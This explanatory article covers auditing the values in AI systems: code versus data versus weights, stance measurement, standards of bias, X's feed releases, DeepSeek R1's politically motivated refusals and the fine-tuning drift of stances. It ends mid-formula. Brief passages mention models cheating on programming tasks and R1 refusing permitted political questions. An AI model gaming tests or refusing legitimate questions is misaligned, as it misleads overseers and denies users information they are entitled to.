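# Auditing the values in AI training data and model weights

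## Where a model's values are stored

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When people ask these models whether to restrict immigration, whether abortion is wrong or how much to spend on climate policy, the answers often lean to one side. Auditing a model's values means using stated methods to find out which way it leans and where the lean came from. Unlike an ordinary software review, an audit usually can't find these leanings by reading the program, because engineers seldom write them down. The model picks up most of them from its training material and stores them as numbers.

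### Code, data and weights

The code is the program that engineers write to define a model's structure, train the model and run it afterwards. The training data are the text, images, ratings or logs from which the model learns. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, makes the same distinction in its definition of open-source AI. It sets separate requirements for information about the data, for the code and for the "parameters", a slightly broader term for the weights.

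A very small model makes the division easy to see. *microgpt*, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in February 2026, is a 200-line Python file that trains and runs a working language model. Its data are about 32,000 first names, and its weights are 4,192 numbers that the program sets at random before training. At each of 1,000 steps, the program takes one name and has the model predict every letter from the letters before it. It then computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next letter. The loss is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls. The program works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. Over the run, the loss falls from about 3.3, the figure for random guessing among 27 symbols, to about 2.37, and the model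 begins to produce plausible new names such as "kamon" and "karia".

The 200 lines of code don't contain the patterns of those names. Karpathy points out that if someone swaps the file for a list of cities or a set of short poems, the model will learn to produce those instead, with no other change to the code. Commercial models have hundreds of billions of weights and train on trillions of tokens, which are words and word fragments. They also need much more engineering, but Karpathy says none of this engineering alters the core algorithm.

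### One program, two opposite preferences

First names don't convey politics well. The ten-line program below is simpler than a language model, and it learns something closer to a value. It reads a file of texts that people have marked "approved" or "rejected", counts the words in each group and gives every word a score.

```
from math import log
from collections import Counter
approved, rejected = Counter(), Counter()
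for line in open("ratings.txt"):
    label, text = line.split("\t")
    counts = approved if label == "approved" else rejected
    counts.update(text.split())
def score(word):
    return log((approved[word] + 1) / (rejected[word] + 1))
weights = {word: score(word) for word in approved | rejected}
```

The score of a word is ln((uses in approved texts + 1) / (uses in rejected texts + 1)), where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding 1 to each count prevents division by zero. A word used equally often in both groups scores 0, a positive score counts in a text's favour, and a negative score counts against it.

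Suppose that in dataset A the word "tradition" occurs once in each of 30 approved texts and 9 rejected ones. Its score is ln(31/10), or 1.13. In dataset B the counts are reversed, so its score is ln(10/31), or -1.13. If the system ranks new texts by adding up their word scores, "tradition" will move a text up the list after training on A and down after training on B.

A reviewer who has only the code sees the same ten lines both times. She can learn from them, for example, that the program rewards resemblance to whatever the raters approved and that it ignores word order. But she cannot tell whether the finished system favours "tradition" or works against it, because that information is in the file of ratings.

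The stored weight does settle the matter, since it is either 1.13 or -1.13. But an auditor can't recover the data from it. A word with 61 uses in approved texts and 19 in rejected ones also scores ln(62/20), or 1.13, so an auditor can't tell from the weight alone whether a preference rests on 39 uses or 80. The weight also doesn't record who the raters were.

Code can also contain preferences, and code review finds the ones that somebody wrote into it. For example, a programmer could add an eleventh line that doubles the score of a favoured word, and a reviewer would catch it. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) describes several ways in which processing can introduce its own bias, including modules that deliberately override what a system has learned in order to keep its choices ethical.

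### The stages of training

A large language model is trained in several rounds on different data, and each round adjusts the same weights. Pretraining is the first round and by far the largest. The model learns to predict the next token across a huge corpus of web pages, books and code, much as *microgpt* does with names. After pretraining, it can continue documents but does not yet behave like an assistant.

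Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example is a prompt with an answer, often a whole conversation, and the model learns to produce similar answers.

Preference optimisation comes next. It uses preference data, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. Some methods first train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well. Others, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

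Real training runs add further steps. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The developers pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then, in a shorter stage, on long documents. After that came supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and finally reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training reinforces those that earn a high score, for example because a program has verified them.

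Olmo 3 is unusual because the institute released the code, the data for each stage and the weights as separate downloads. It also released checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. An outsider can use checkpoints to ask a model the same question before and after a given stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses checkpoints from Olmo and Apertus, another open model family, to follow changes through post-training, which is all the training after the base model is complete. Values can enter at any stage, and experiments are needed to find out which stage sets them.

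### Values and stances

In an audit, a model's value is a consistent tendency to favour one side of a question that facts alone do not settle. This definition does not assume that the model cares about anything. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two questions about immigration. "What is the current immigration rate?" has a factual answer, but "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" calls for a judgement, and a model that answers it will usually reveal a leaning.

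An auditor cannot observe such a tendency directly and has to infer it from stances. A stance is the position (support, neutral or oppose) that one text or answer takes on one issue. A single stance is weak evidence, since a model may back a policy under one wording of the question and stay neutral under another. Bhatia and colleagues therefore estimate a value from many stances. They ask a model 50 questions on a topic, collect five answers to each, and have a second model estimate the probability that each answer is supportive, neutral or opposed. They define the model's value on topic T as the average, over all the questions and answers, of p(s | x, y, T), the probability of stance s given question x and answer y. The result is three numbers that add up to one. A model with 0.6 for support, 0.3 for neutral and 0.1 for opposition leans fairly clearly towards support, and a second measurement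 after more training would show whether that lean had grown.

The same procedure works on training data, because documents and sample answers also contain stances. Auditors can therefore compare a model's training data and its outputs on the same scale.

It works best where a text states its position, but much of ordinary language expresses values less explicitly. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with idioms. Australians speak of "tall poppies" with some suspicion of conspicuous success, while the American saying that the squeaky wheel gets the grease recommends speaking up for oneself. A corpus that uses one idiom often and the other rarely conveys an attitude to self-assertion, even if no sentence in it argues for one. Johnson and colleagues studied OpenAI's GPT-3, whose training data was more than 93%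 English.

### Bias relative to what?

Danks and London prefer an older, more neutral sense of "bias" than the everyday accusation. They use it to mean deviation from a standard, and they add that the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Their example is a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh, which may show no bias by the standard of driving there but is biased by the standard of driving across the United States, where the manufacturer means to sell it, because it has learned one city's driving habits. A deviation can also be deliberate. Because care is currently distributed unjustly, a developer might train a system for allocating healthcare on data that depart from current statistics.

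The usual standards for judging bias on political and moral questions are the opinion of some population, the judgement of experts, and even treatment of the two sides. These can easily give different results for the same model. Suppose 70% of the public and 95% of the relevant experts support a policy, and a model endorses it in 70% of its answers and opposes it in the rest. The model is unbiased by the standard of public opinion, biased against the policy by the standard of expert judgement, and biased in favour of it by the standard of even treatment. If a report called the model "biased" without naming the standard, readers couldn't tell which standard applied.

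A Swiss comparison suggests that "the population" is also too vague a standard for judging a model's political lean. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the policy questionnaire that Swiss parliamentary candidates fill in, and found that the models clustered to the left of the centre of the elected parliament. Barmettler also gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 real referenda and asked them to vote. One of them, GPT-5.4, leans left of parliament but sided with the majority of voters 97.9% of the time. The change of standard is not the only possible cause of this contrast, because the questions also changed, from general policy proposals on a four-point scale to concrete measures with a yes or no answer. Even so, the contrast shows that a model to the left of parliament can't be assumed to be to the left of the electorate.

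Even treatment doesn't depend on how many people hold a view. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tests for it by asking a model to argue for a position and against it. Another model then judges whether both requests got equal help. In the main test, the judge graded 85.5% of the pairs as even-handed. The paper separately measures where the model's supposedly neutral text falls between its own two argued cases. This is sensible because a model could help both sides equally and still write background material that is closer to one of them.

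Accuracy can conflict with political balance. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) reports that reward models trained on datasets of true and false statements tended to score left-leaning statements higher. The datasets may be slanted, or truthfulness and political balance may conflict on some topics. The result doesn't establish which explanation is right. An auditor who had used only one standard, accuracy or balance, would not have noticed the problem.

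Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model can be truly neutral. A moderate view is still a political position, and saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even a factual answer can favour one side. For example, a model that answers a question about how much to spend on schools by giving the current share of the budget may seem to endorse that share. They conclude that developers should pursue approximations to neutrality and be open about the trade-offs of each.

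An auditor can at least write down the chosen approximation. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a comparison of xAI's AI-written encyclopedia with the volunteer-written one, lists eight things a neutral article should do, including presenting all significant viewpoints fairly and in proportion. Proportion is already a choice, since equal treatment would give a fringe view half the page. The list draws on Wikipedia's own policy and might have favoured Wikipedia, so the study repeated its assessments on 100 pairs of articles without the list. The direction of the verdicts hardly changed.

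### What an audit can examine

To audit a system is to examine it by stated methods and report what it does or contains. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) also requires the process to be independent, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading developers, would give auditors deep access to information that companies keep private. Mökander and colleagues separate compliance audits, which compare a system with a fixed rule, from risk audits, in which auditors ask open-ended questions about how the system works. A compliance audit of values raises the problem of standards, because someone has to choose the rule first.

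An audit of values can examine published code, data, answers and weights. All four are easy to read in the word-score program. The code gives the scoring rule, and the data give the counts, 30 and 9. An auditor can test the answers by giving the system two texts that differ only in the word "tradition" and seeing which one it ranks higher. The weights list the figure 1.13 next to "tradition".

Source code matters less when the system is a large language model. Mökander and colleagues write that auditing an older system built from explicit rules means reviewing its source code, whereas auditing a language model means asking how developers designed it, what data they used and how it performs on tests. The training data may run to trillions of tokens, and many developers do not publish it. The model's answers are the most accessible evidence, because anyone who can question the model can collect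 them. Auditors call this black-box access, and it covers only the questions someone thought to ask. White-box access means being able to inspect the weights and the activity inside the model as it runs. Unlike the ten-line program, a language model has no entry labelled "tradition" or "immigration" with a score beside it. Any leaning it has on such a subject is usually spread over a great many weights, each of which also serves other purposes.

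## What publishing the code or the weights shows

When people complain that an AI system favours one side, the company behind it sometimes publishes part of the system. X, formerly Twitter, has published code for the program that ranks posts in users' feeds. Other companies, such as the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, have published their language models' weights. Outsiders can learn different things from code and from weights, and companies that publish either one usually keep the training data private.

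### What a code review can establish

A reviewer who has a program's source code can find the rules that people wrote into it, such as an instruction to hide posts from blocked accounts, and the constants they set by hand, such as the number of followers an account needs before a spam check applies. She can also list the signals the program takes in. If a program that ranks job applicants never reads their age, she can see this in the code, although the program might still infer age from the year of a degree. She can check whether the program puts everyone through the same procedure or sends some people down a separate path. But, as with the word-score program, she can't tell from the code what the system has learned from its data.

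*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) makes a broader version of this argument about automated decisions by governments and companies. It argues that source code is neither sufficient nor necessary for holding the decision-maker to account. Code isn't sufficient because even experts struggle to predict a complex program's behaviour by reading it, and because the outcome also depends on the data and on everything around the program. An outsider also can't tell whether the published code is the code that ran. One of the paper's examples is the US visa lottery. A reader might confirm that the code draws winners at random and still not know whether officials reran it until they liked the winners.

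Cryptography lets an agency prove that it followed its rule without publishing the code. Before making any decisions, the agency publishes a commitment, which keeps the rule secret but prevents the agency from changing it later. With each decision, the agency supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify that the committed rule produced this result from this person's data without seeing the rule or the data. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity, meaning that the agency fixed its rules in advance and applied the same ones to everybody. A rule applied this way can still be unfair, so someone also has to find out what it does.

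### X's feed from 2023 to 2026

X's "For You" feed is a good test of these arguments because the company has published its code several times, and the system changed greatly between releases. The feed mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from other accounts, and a ranking program decides the order.

Twitter first released the code in March 2023. X lists the main components in the repository, many of which engineers designed for a particular purpose. Tweepcred gave each user a reputation score, using a version of the PageRank method that Google developed for web pages. Real-graph estimated how likely one user was to interact with another, and SimClusters sorted users into communities. Readers also found some of the scoring constants. For example, a reply that drew a response from the original author counted as much as 75 retweets.

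Outsiders could therefore criticise specific choices. But Twitter withheld the training data and model weights, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *X's Reply-spam it's limited, you deserve to know why* (2026), a blogger's review of the releases. The political scientist Sol Messing, in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, called the release "highly redacted" and incomplete, though he saw no sign that the published parts were inauthentic.

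X published a new codebase in January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* quotes the company as saying it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system". X replaced these with a transformer (the kind of neural network used in chatbots) adapted from its Grok language model. The transformer predicts how a user will react to each new post based on their history of likes, replies and other actions.

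Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports the complaints that followed. X had withheld the scoring constants "for security reasons", although it had published them in 2023. It also had not released the trained transformer or any information about its training data. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University said the training data were among the things he most wanted to see, because a model trained on biased data might stay biased whatever else the engineers did.

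Both the old system and the new one used predictions to rank posts. The 2023 repository already included a neural network for ranking, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes a formula that gave a high weight to the predicted probability of negative feedback. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, overstated the difference when he told Engadget that the old system had scored posts by their actual numbers of likes and shares, whereas the new one uses predictions. The bigger change was that engineers had stopped designing most of the inputs to the predictions, so code reviewers had less to read.

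### What X added in May and August 2026

On May 15, 2026, X added a program that outsiders could run from start to finish, together with a small trained model. This sample takes up about 3 gigabytes and, according to X (2026), has two transformer layers and four attention heads, the parts of a transformer that relate items in a sequence to one another. X says that the production model has more layers and wider embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent users and posts, but doesn't say how much larger it is. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale calls the sample "a toy" and guesses that the production model is at least ten times larger in every respect. An engineer can use the sample to check that the parts fit together as X describes, but not to find out what X's users see.

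The documentation from May also gives the scoring formula:

Final score = Σ (weight_i × P(action_i))

P(action_i) is the transformer's estimate of the probability that this user will take action i, such as liking the post or blocking its author. The weight in the formula is a constant that X's staff choose. It is called a scoring constant below to distinguish it from the learned weights inside the transformer.

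X released the values of these constants on August 13, 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for a Russian security news site, gives the main ones:

| Predicted action | Scoring constant |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
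| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Some readers misunderstood the last figure. Since 234 is 468 times 0.5, they concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note the next day explaining that the constants multiply probabilities, not counts. According to the note, the average probability of a report is less than a thousandth of that of a like. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.05 to the score and the possible report subtracts 0.0234.

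The constants do reflect a choice by X to reward posts that provoke replies, and anybody can now see that choice and object to it. Suppose the transformer predicts a 10% chance that a user will like post A and a 1% chance that they will reply to it. Counting only those two actions, A scores 0.05 + 0.05, or 0.10. Post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.15, or 0.17, and ranks above A.

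But the ranking depends just as much on the 3% prediction. If the transformer had predicted a 1% chance of a reply to B, the post would have scored 0.07 and ranked below A. Nobody can tell from the constants whether the transformer predicts more replies to posts about immigration than to posts about schools, or more to one party's posts than to the other's. It learned to make those predictions from users' behaviour, and X hasn't released the weights that produce them.

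A deliberate favour for one account would be hard to rule out for the same reason. A reviewer with a complete copy of the code could find a hand-written boost for Elon Musk, X's owner. But if the transformer had learned from past behaviour to expect high engagement with Musk's posts, they would also rise, even though the code contained no such boost.

### Rules that remained in the code

In the same documentation, X limits its statement about hand-engineered features, saying that it does no manual feature engineering "for content relevance". Many rules still act before and after the transformer. In the August code, Antipov found a multiplier of 0.75 for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Another multiplier lowers the score of an author who has already appeared, halving it each time down to a floor of 0.25. New authors also get a boost, with limits of 1,000 followers and 1,000 views.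 SimClusters, a component from 2023, still helps to find posts by strangers.

Some of the remaining rules treat groups of people differently. For Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026), the blogger Clayton Bax read the part of the code that deals with coordinated spam in replies. A language model flags suspicious replies, and ordinary code confirms or rejects them. If the code confirms one, the program sets the reply's score to zero and attaches a label that can limit its visibility. The check doesn't run under posts by authors with fewer than 1,000 followers. It also skips replies from accounts with a high internal reputation score or a grey badge, which X gives to governments and international organisations.

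These exemptions may be sensible, since spam under a small account's posts reaches few people and a government ministry is unlikely to run a spam ring. Still, someone at X decided to treat official accounts more leniently, and Bax could discover this only because X had published the code. Code review is the right method for finding choices like this, and the August release made many more of them visible. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which reproduces part of a TechCrunch report, puts the new codebase at 10 to 15 times the size of the old one.

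Several important parts are still missing. The anonymous guide *What's missing* (2026) lists the live weights of the ranking model, the prompts that instruct the language model behind some of the filters, and the method for assembling a user's history. X also replaced several cut-off values with a placeholder, 9.99. Bax found a code comment in which X explains that it left out the prompts to make the system harder to game. The worry is reasonable, since spammers would read the prompts too, but the prompts also contain X's instructions to the model on what counts as spam. Antipov notes that X did include the code for training the ranking model, with synthetic data to run it on. An outsider can therefore train a model of the same design, but it will have learned from the data of invented users.

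### Does the published code match the live system?

Kroll and colleagues' point about the visa lottery also applies to X. Bax writes that he couldn't verify that the released code matches what X runs, and that nobody outside the company can do so without the production weights. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Musk promised to publish X's whole codebase without exception after a security review, and to invite third parties to confirm that the live system matches it. The August release left parts of the codebase out. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reports that X showed the code to some researchers in advance, but reading the code early doesn't confirm that it matches the running service.

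Cryptography could in principle let users confirm which model produced their feeds without seeing its weights. Soon after the 2023 release, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and colleagues proposed that Twitter do this by committing to its ranking model and attaching zero-knowledge proofs to its rankings.

A snapshot also goes out of date. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted in 2023 that platforms often adjust their scoring constants, and that Twitter had already updated the file once since releasing it. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that Musk announced two more changes to the recommendation system in October 2026, so the constants from August may no longer describe the feed.

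### An experiment on the 2023 feed

Researchers can find out which way a feed leans in practice by varying what people see and measuring the result. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues did this without X's cooperation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). Their experiment ran for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, a few months after Twitter first published its code. It therefore tested the 2023 system, and its results can't be applied to the transformer that X described in 2026.

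X let users choose between the algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Gauthier and colleagues recruited active users in the United States through the polling company YouGov, assigned each of them at random to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it. The final survey had 4,965 respondents. Before the study, about three-quarters of the participants used the algorithmic feed and the rest used the chronological one, so the researchers could separately study the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

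Switching on the algorithm moved some opinions to the right. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. These estimates rest on about 1,200 people and are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.7 to 8.7 points and 0.8 to 10.2 points respectively. The evidence is firmer for an index combining all the questions on policy and current events, which rose by 0.12 standard deviations, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.21.

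Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. In this larger group of nearly 3,800 people, the differences on the same two questions were about one percentage point or less. Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people identified with, or on affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one.

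The researchers have a plausible explanation for the asymmetry. They collected posts from some participants' feeds with a browser extension and found that, compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists. Those who later switch back still follow these accounts, so their chronological feed has changed too.

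Someone who had only read the code would have struggled to predict this. None of the components that X lists for the 2023 system has a stated political purpose. The code did label posts by Musk, Democrats and Republicans, but Bax notes that press reports described these labels as monitoring tools. The experiment doesn't show why the algorithm favoured conservative content. Conservative posts may have drawn more engagement, which the system was built to reward, or someone at the company may have made a choice that had this effect.

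### Open weights and DeepSeek R1

X published most of the code surrounding its trained model but withheld the model itself. Companies that release open weights do roughly the reverse. In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model trained to reason through problems before answering, under a permissive licence that let anyone download and modify them. DeepSeek described its training method in a paper but didn't release the training data.

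An auditor who has downloaded a model's weights can first run the model outside the company's website. Doing this with R1 helped explain why DeepSeek's own app refused to discuss topics such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, and sometimes deleted an answer it had begun to write. A filter in the app could have caused this, but copies of R1 running on other people's computers, with no such filter, also refused many of these questions or answered with the Chinese government's position. At least part of the behaviour therefore comes from the weights.

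*R1dacted* (2025), by Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, examines these refusals using a large set of politically sensitive prompts that R1 refused and other models answered. The researchers varied the topic, wording and language to see how consistent the refusals were. They also tested whether the refusals had carried over to distilled models, which are smaller models trained on R1's output. They concluded that the pattern probably results from choices made in training. Because they selected prompts that R1 refuses, their collection can't show how often R1 refuses political questions in general. But because other models answered the same prompts, ordinary chatbot caution is a less likely explanation for the refusals.

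The weights don't show which training choices caused the slant. DeepSeek's staff might have written sample refusals to comply with Chinese rules on AI services, or raters might have marked evasive answers as better. Some of the slant could also come from Chinese web pages in the pretraining data. An auditor would need the data from each stage to tell these causes apart.

Because the weights were public, another company could try to remove the behaviour. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, released a retrained version called R1 1776 in February 2025. It worked with experts to identify about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, collected around 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained the model to answer factually. Perplexity reported that the new model answered questions on these topics and that its reasoning ability was about the same as before.

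Rager, Wendler and colleagues tested a smaller model from the same project in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025). Their method writes the start of the model's answer so that the model continues by listing topics it won't discuss, then checks which of those topics it actually refuses. At full precision, the retrained model largely avoided refusals in line with the Chinese government's position. Those refusals came back in a quantised copy, in which each weight is stored less precisely to save memory. Rounding the weights can't have added new political content. A reasonable reading is that Perplexity's training had suppressed the old behaviour without erasing it, and that small errors in the weights were enough to undo some of the suppression.

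Many people run quantised copies of open models, and Perplexity's tests of the full-precision model did not guarantee the same results for those copies. Auditors of open weights should therefore state exactly which copy their report covers.

### What "open source" requires for AI

DeepSeek's release raises the question of how much a developer must publish before calling a model open source. The Open Source Initiative answered it in October 2024 with version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. The definition requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must release the weights and the complete code for training and running the model, on terms that preserve those freedoms.

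The definition requires the developer to provide "data information" about the training data, but not the data themselves. This information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The developer must describe all the data, including any it can't share, and explain where they came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered them. It must also list the data that are publicly available or can be obtained from third parties, including for a fee.

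The Initiative had practical reasons for stopping there. A hospital may be able to train a model on patient records but have no right to publish them, and some uses of a text that copyright law allows in one country are illegal in another. Supporters of the definition argued that requiring developers to release all the data would confine open-source AI to the few fields where everything is free to share.

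Critics thought the definition conceded too much. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, argued that it erodes the meaning of "open source", because people can't fully study or reproduce a model without its data. The Free Software Foundation, which developed the idea of free software in the 1980s, holds that a machine-learning system is free only if its training data are also free. It accepts that there can be good moral reasons to withhold medical records, but it would still call such a system non-free, while saying that using it may be excusable.

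For an audit of values, the critics have the stronger case. In the word-score program, a developer could accurately describe the ratings file as "several hundred magazine paragraphs, rated by volunteers", and a reader still wouldn't know whether the raters had favoured "tradition". The phrase "substantially equivalent" doesn't help much either, because the definition doesn't specify whether it covers two models that get the same marks in mathematics and coding but give opposite answers about immigration. Still, a good description would be far more useful than what most developers of open-weight models now provide. An auditor would at least know which sources to look at and whose ratings shaped the answers.

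### Fully open models

A few developers also publish their training data. Outsiders can search the texts that Olmo 3 was trained on, for example, and researchers have begun to analyse them for political content.

Apertus is a Swiss counterpart, released in September 2025 by the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its developers trained it on publicly available data in more than 1,000 languages, excluding websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. They published the training code, the checkpoints and the data preparation scripts, so others can reconstruct the corpus. They also published the charter of values they used when training the model to answer questions on controversial topics. Because the charter is public, an auditor can compare it with the model's answers.

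Even with a full release, an auditor has to trust that the published data are the data the developer used. Repeating the whole training run would settle the matter, but it would cost about as much as building the model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud describe cheaper checks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). An auditor can start from one checkpoint, train on the next portion of the published data, and see whether the result is close to the developer's next checkpoint. She can also test whether a checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the documents it was supposedly just trained on, as models tend to be. If it isn't, the developer's account of the data is probably wrong.

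## How values pass from training data into weights

Developers make many decisions about training data and write some of them down. A script that removes certain websites from a corpus reflects a preference, and so does an instruction that tells raters what a good answer looks like. Anyone who can see these files can object to what is in them. This is the main exception to the claim that a model's values escape review. Other leanings come from the data itself without anyone having to choose them.

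### Choices that someone wrote down

Before pretraining, developers can influence a model's behaviour by selecting, filtering or reweighting texts, as *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) notes. They do this with scripts and settings that a reviewer could read. For example, in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI from a web corpus, including negative mentions of fictional machines such as HAL 9000. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and anyone who reads the list can dispute an entry.

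Some filters are harder to review because they rely on trained classifiers. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to score documents for harm from 0 to 5 and treated a score of 3 or more as harmful. A reviewer can easily find the cut-off but can't tell from the script how the classifier would score an angry political speech. Many developers also start from a base model released by another company, and often can't see or change its pretraining data.

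In supervised fine-tuning, the main question is who writes the example answers. For Alpaca, a widely used dataset, people wrote 175 instructions with answers, and an OpenAI model generated about 52,000 more from them. WildChat consists of conversations that people had with OpenAI's chatbots. A reviewer can read Alpaca's starting examples, but most answers in both datasets reflect the tendencies of the OpenAI models that produced them.

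Preference data depend on raters and their instructions. The labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset reflect which answer raters judged more helpful or less harmful. UltraFeedback scores answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Neither set of criteria includes politics. If two answers about abortion take different stances, the rater has to decide whether that difference makes one more helpful.

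Some developers also publish a document describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Many steps separate such a document from the weights. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic built one training set from its constitution. Anthropic split the constitution into sections and had Claude invent situations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma. Claude then drafted answers and rewrote each one to fit the relevant section. Someone who had read only the constitution would not know about the rewriting, but without it the trained model misbehaved in 19% of test cases, compared with about 1% with it.

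A reviewer also can't assume that a written rule had its intended effect. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2026 that removing examples of an unwanted behaviour from fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly.

### Fine-tuning and a model's stances

Bhatia and colleagues followed four base models through later training to find out when a model acquires its stances. Two were Llama 3 models from Meta, with 3 and 8 billion weights, and two were Qwen 3 models from Alibaba, with 4 and 8 billion. They fine-tuned the models on either WildChat or Alpaca, saved checkpoints along the way and asked each checkpoint 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics. The questions came from prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for an earlier project.

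As before, a model's value on a topic is its average probability of supporting, staying neutral or opposing. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its verdicts matched the researchers' own in 92% of a sample of 100. Two measures describe how a value changes:

Drift magnitude = probability of a stance at the end of a stage − its probability at the start

Drift time = training steps until the stance is close to its highest or lowest point ÷ all steps in the stage

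"Close" means within the 95% confidence interval of that extreme. For example, if neutral answers rise from 0.30 to 0.68, the drift magnitude is 0.38. A drift time of 0.09 means the change was essentially complete after 9% of training.

Those figures are the actual magnitude and time for neutral answers about immigration when the smaller Llama model was trained on WildChat. When the same base model was trained on Alpaca, neutral answers rose by only 0.01 and supportive ones by 0.15. The datasets lean the same way. Of the examples related to the 11 topics, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral, while 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

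Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of WildChat's neutral examples and found that 62% were refusals, which they trace to GPT-3.5. A model trained on such examples may learn to decline questions about immigration more than to explain both sides. The people who assembled WildChat and Alpaca wanted to help models follow instructions, and no file in either dataset records a decision about immigration.

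The two datasets differ in stance, but WildChat also has over five times as many training examples, and its prompts come from real users. The comparison shows that the choice of fine-tuning data can change a model's values quickly, but it doesn't show that the proportion of supportive examples caused the change.

Google DeepMind's team found related evidence in much larger models. It applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models behaved very similarly to the production versions on tests of refusals, cheating on programming tasks and choices in ethical dilemmas. The team doesn't extend this finding to other companies' models, and it attributes the result to pretraining and fine-tuning together because the experiment can't separate their effects.

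### Why ordinary preference data change little

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their fine-tuned models on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and SimPO. PPO uses a reward model and penalises the language model for moving far from its starting point. SimPO is a simpler variant of DPO that largely stops updating the model once the better answer is ahead by a set margin.

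No method moved any stance on abortion by more than 0.13 with UltraFeedback. The researchers describe the overall effect as minimal, but this understates the effect on climate policy, where PPO raised support by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27. Even so, most of the stances from fine-tuning remained.

The researchers attribute this to a small "value gap" in the data. They measure the gap as the distance between the stance probabilities of the two answers in a pair. Suppose the better answer scores 0.1 for support, 0.8 for neutral and 0.1 for opposition, and the worse one scores 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The distance is √(0² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14, out of a maximum of 1.41. Most pairs in both datasets had a small gap, and their answers differed mainly in length, tone or style.

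The loss that DPO minimises makes it clear why this matters:

Loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(better) / π₀(better)) − log(π(worse) / π₀(worse))])

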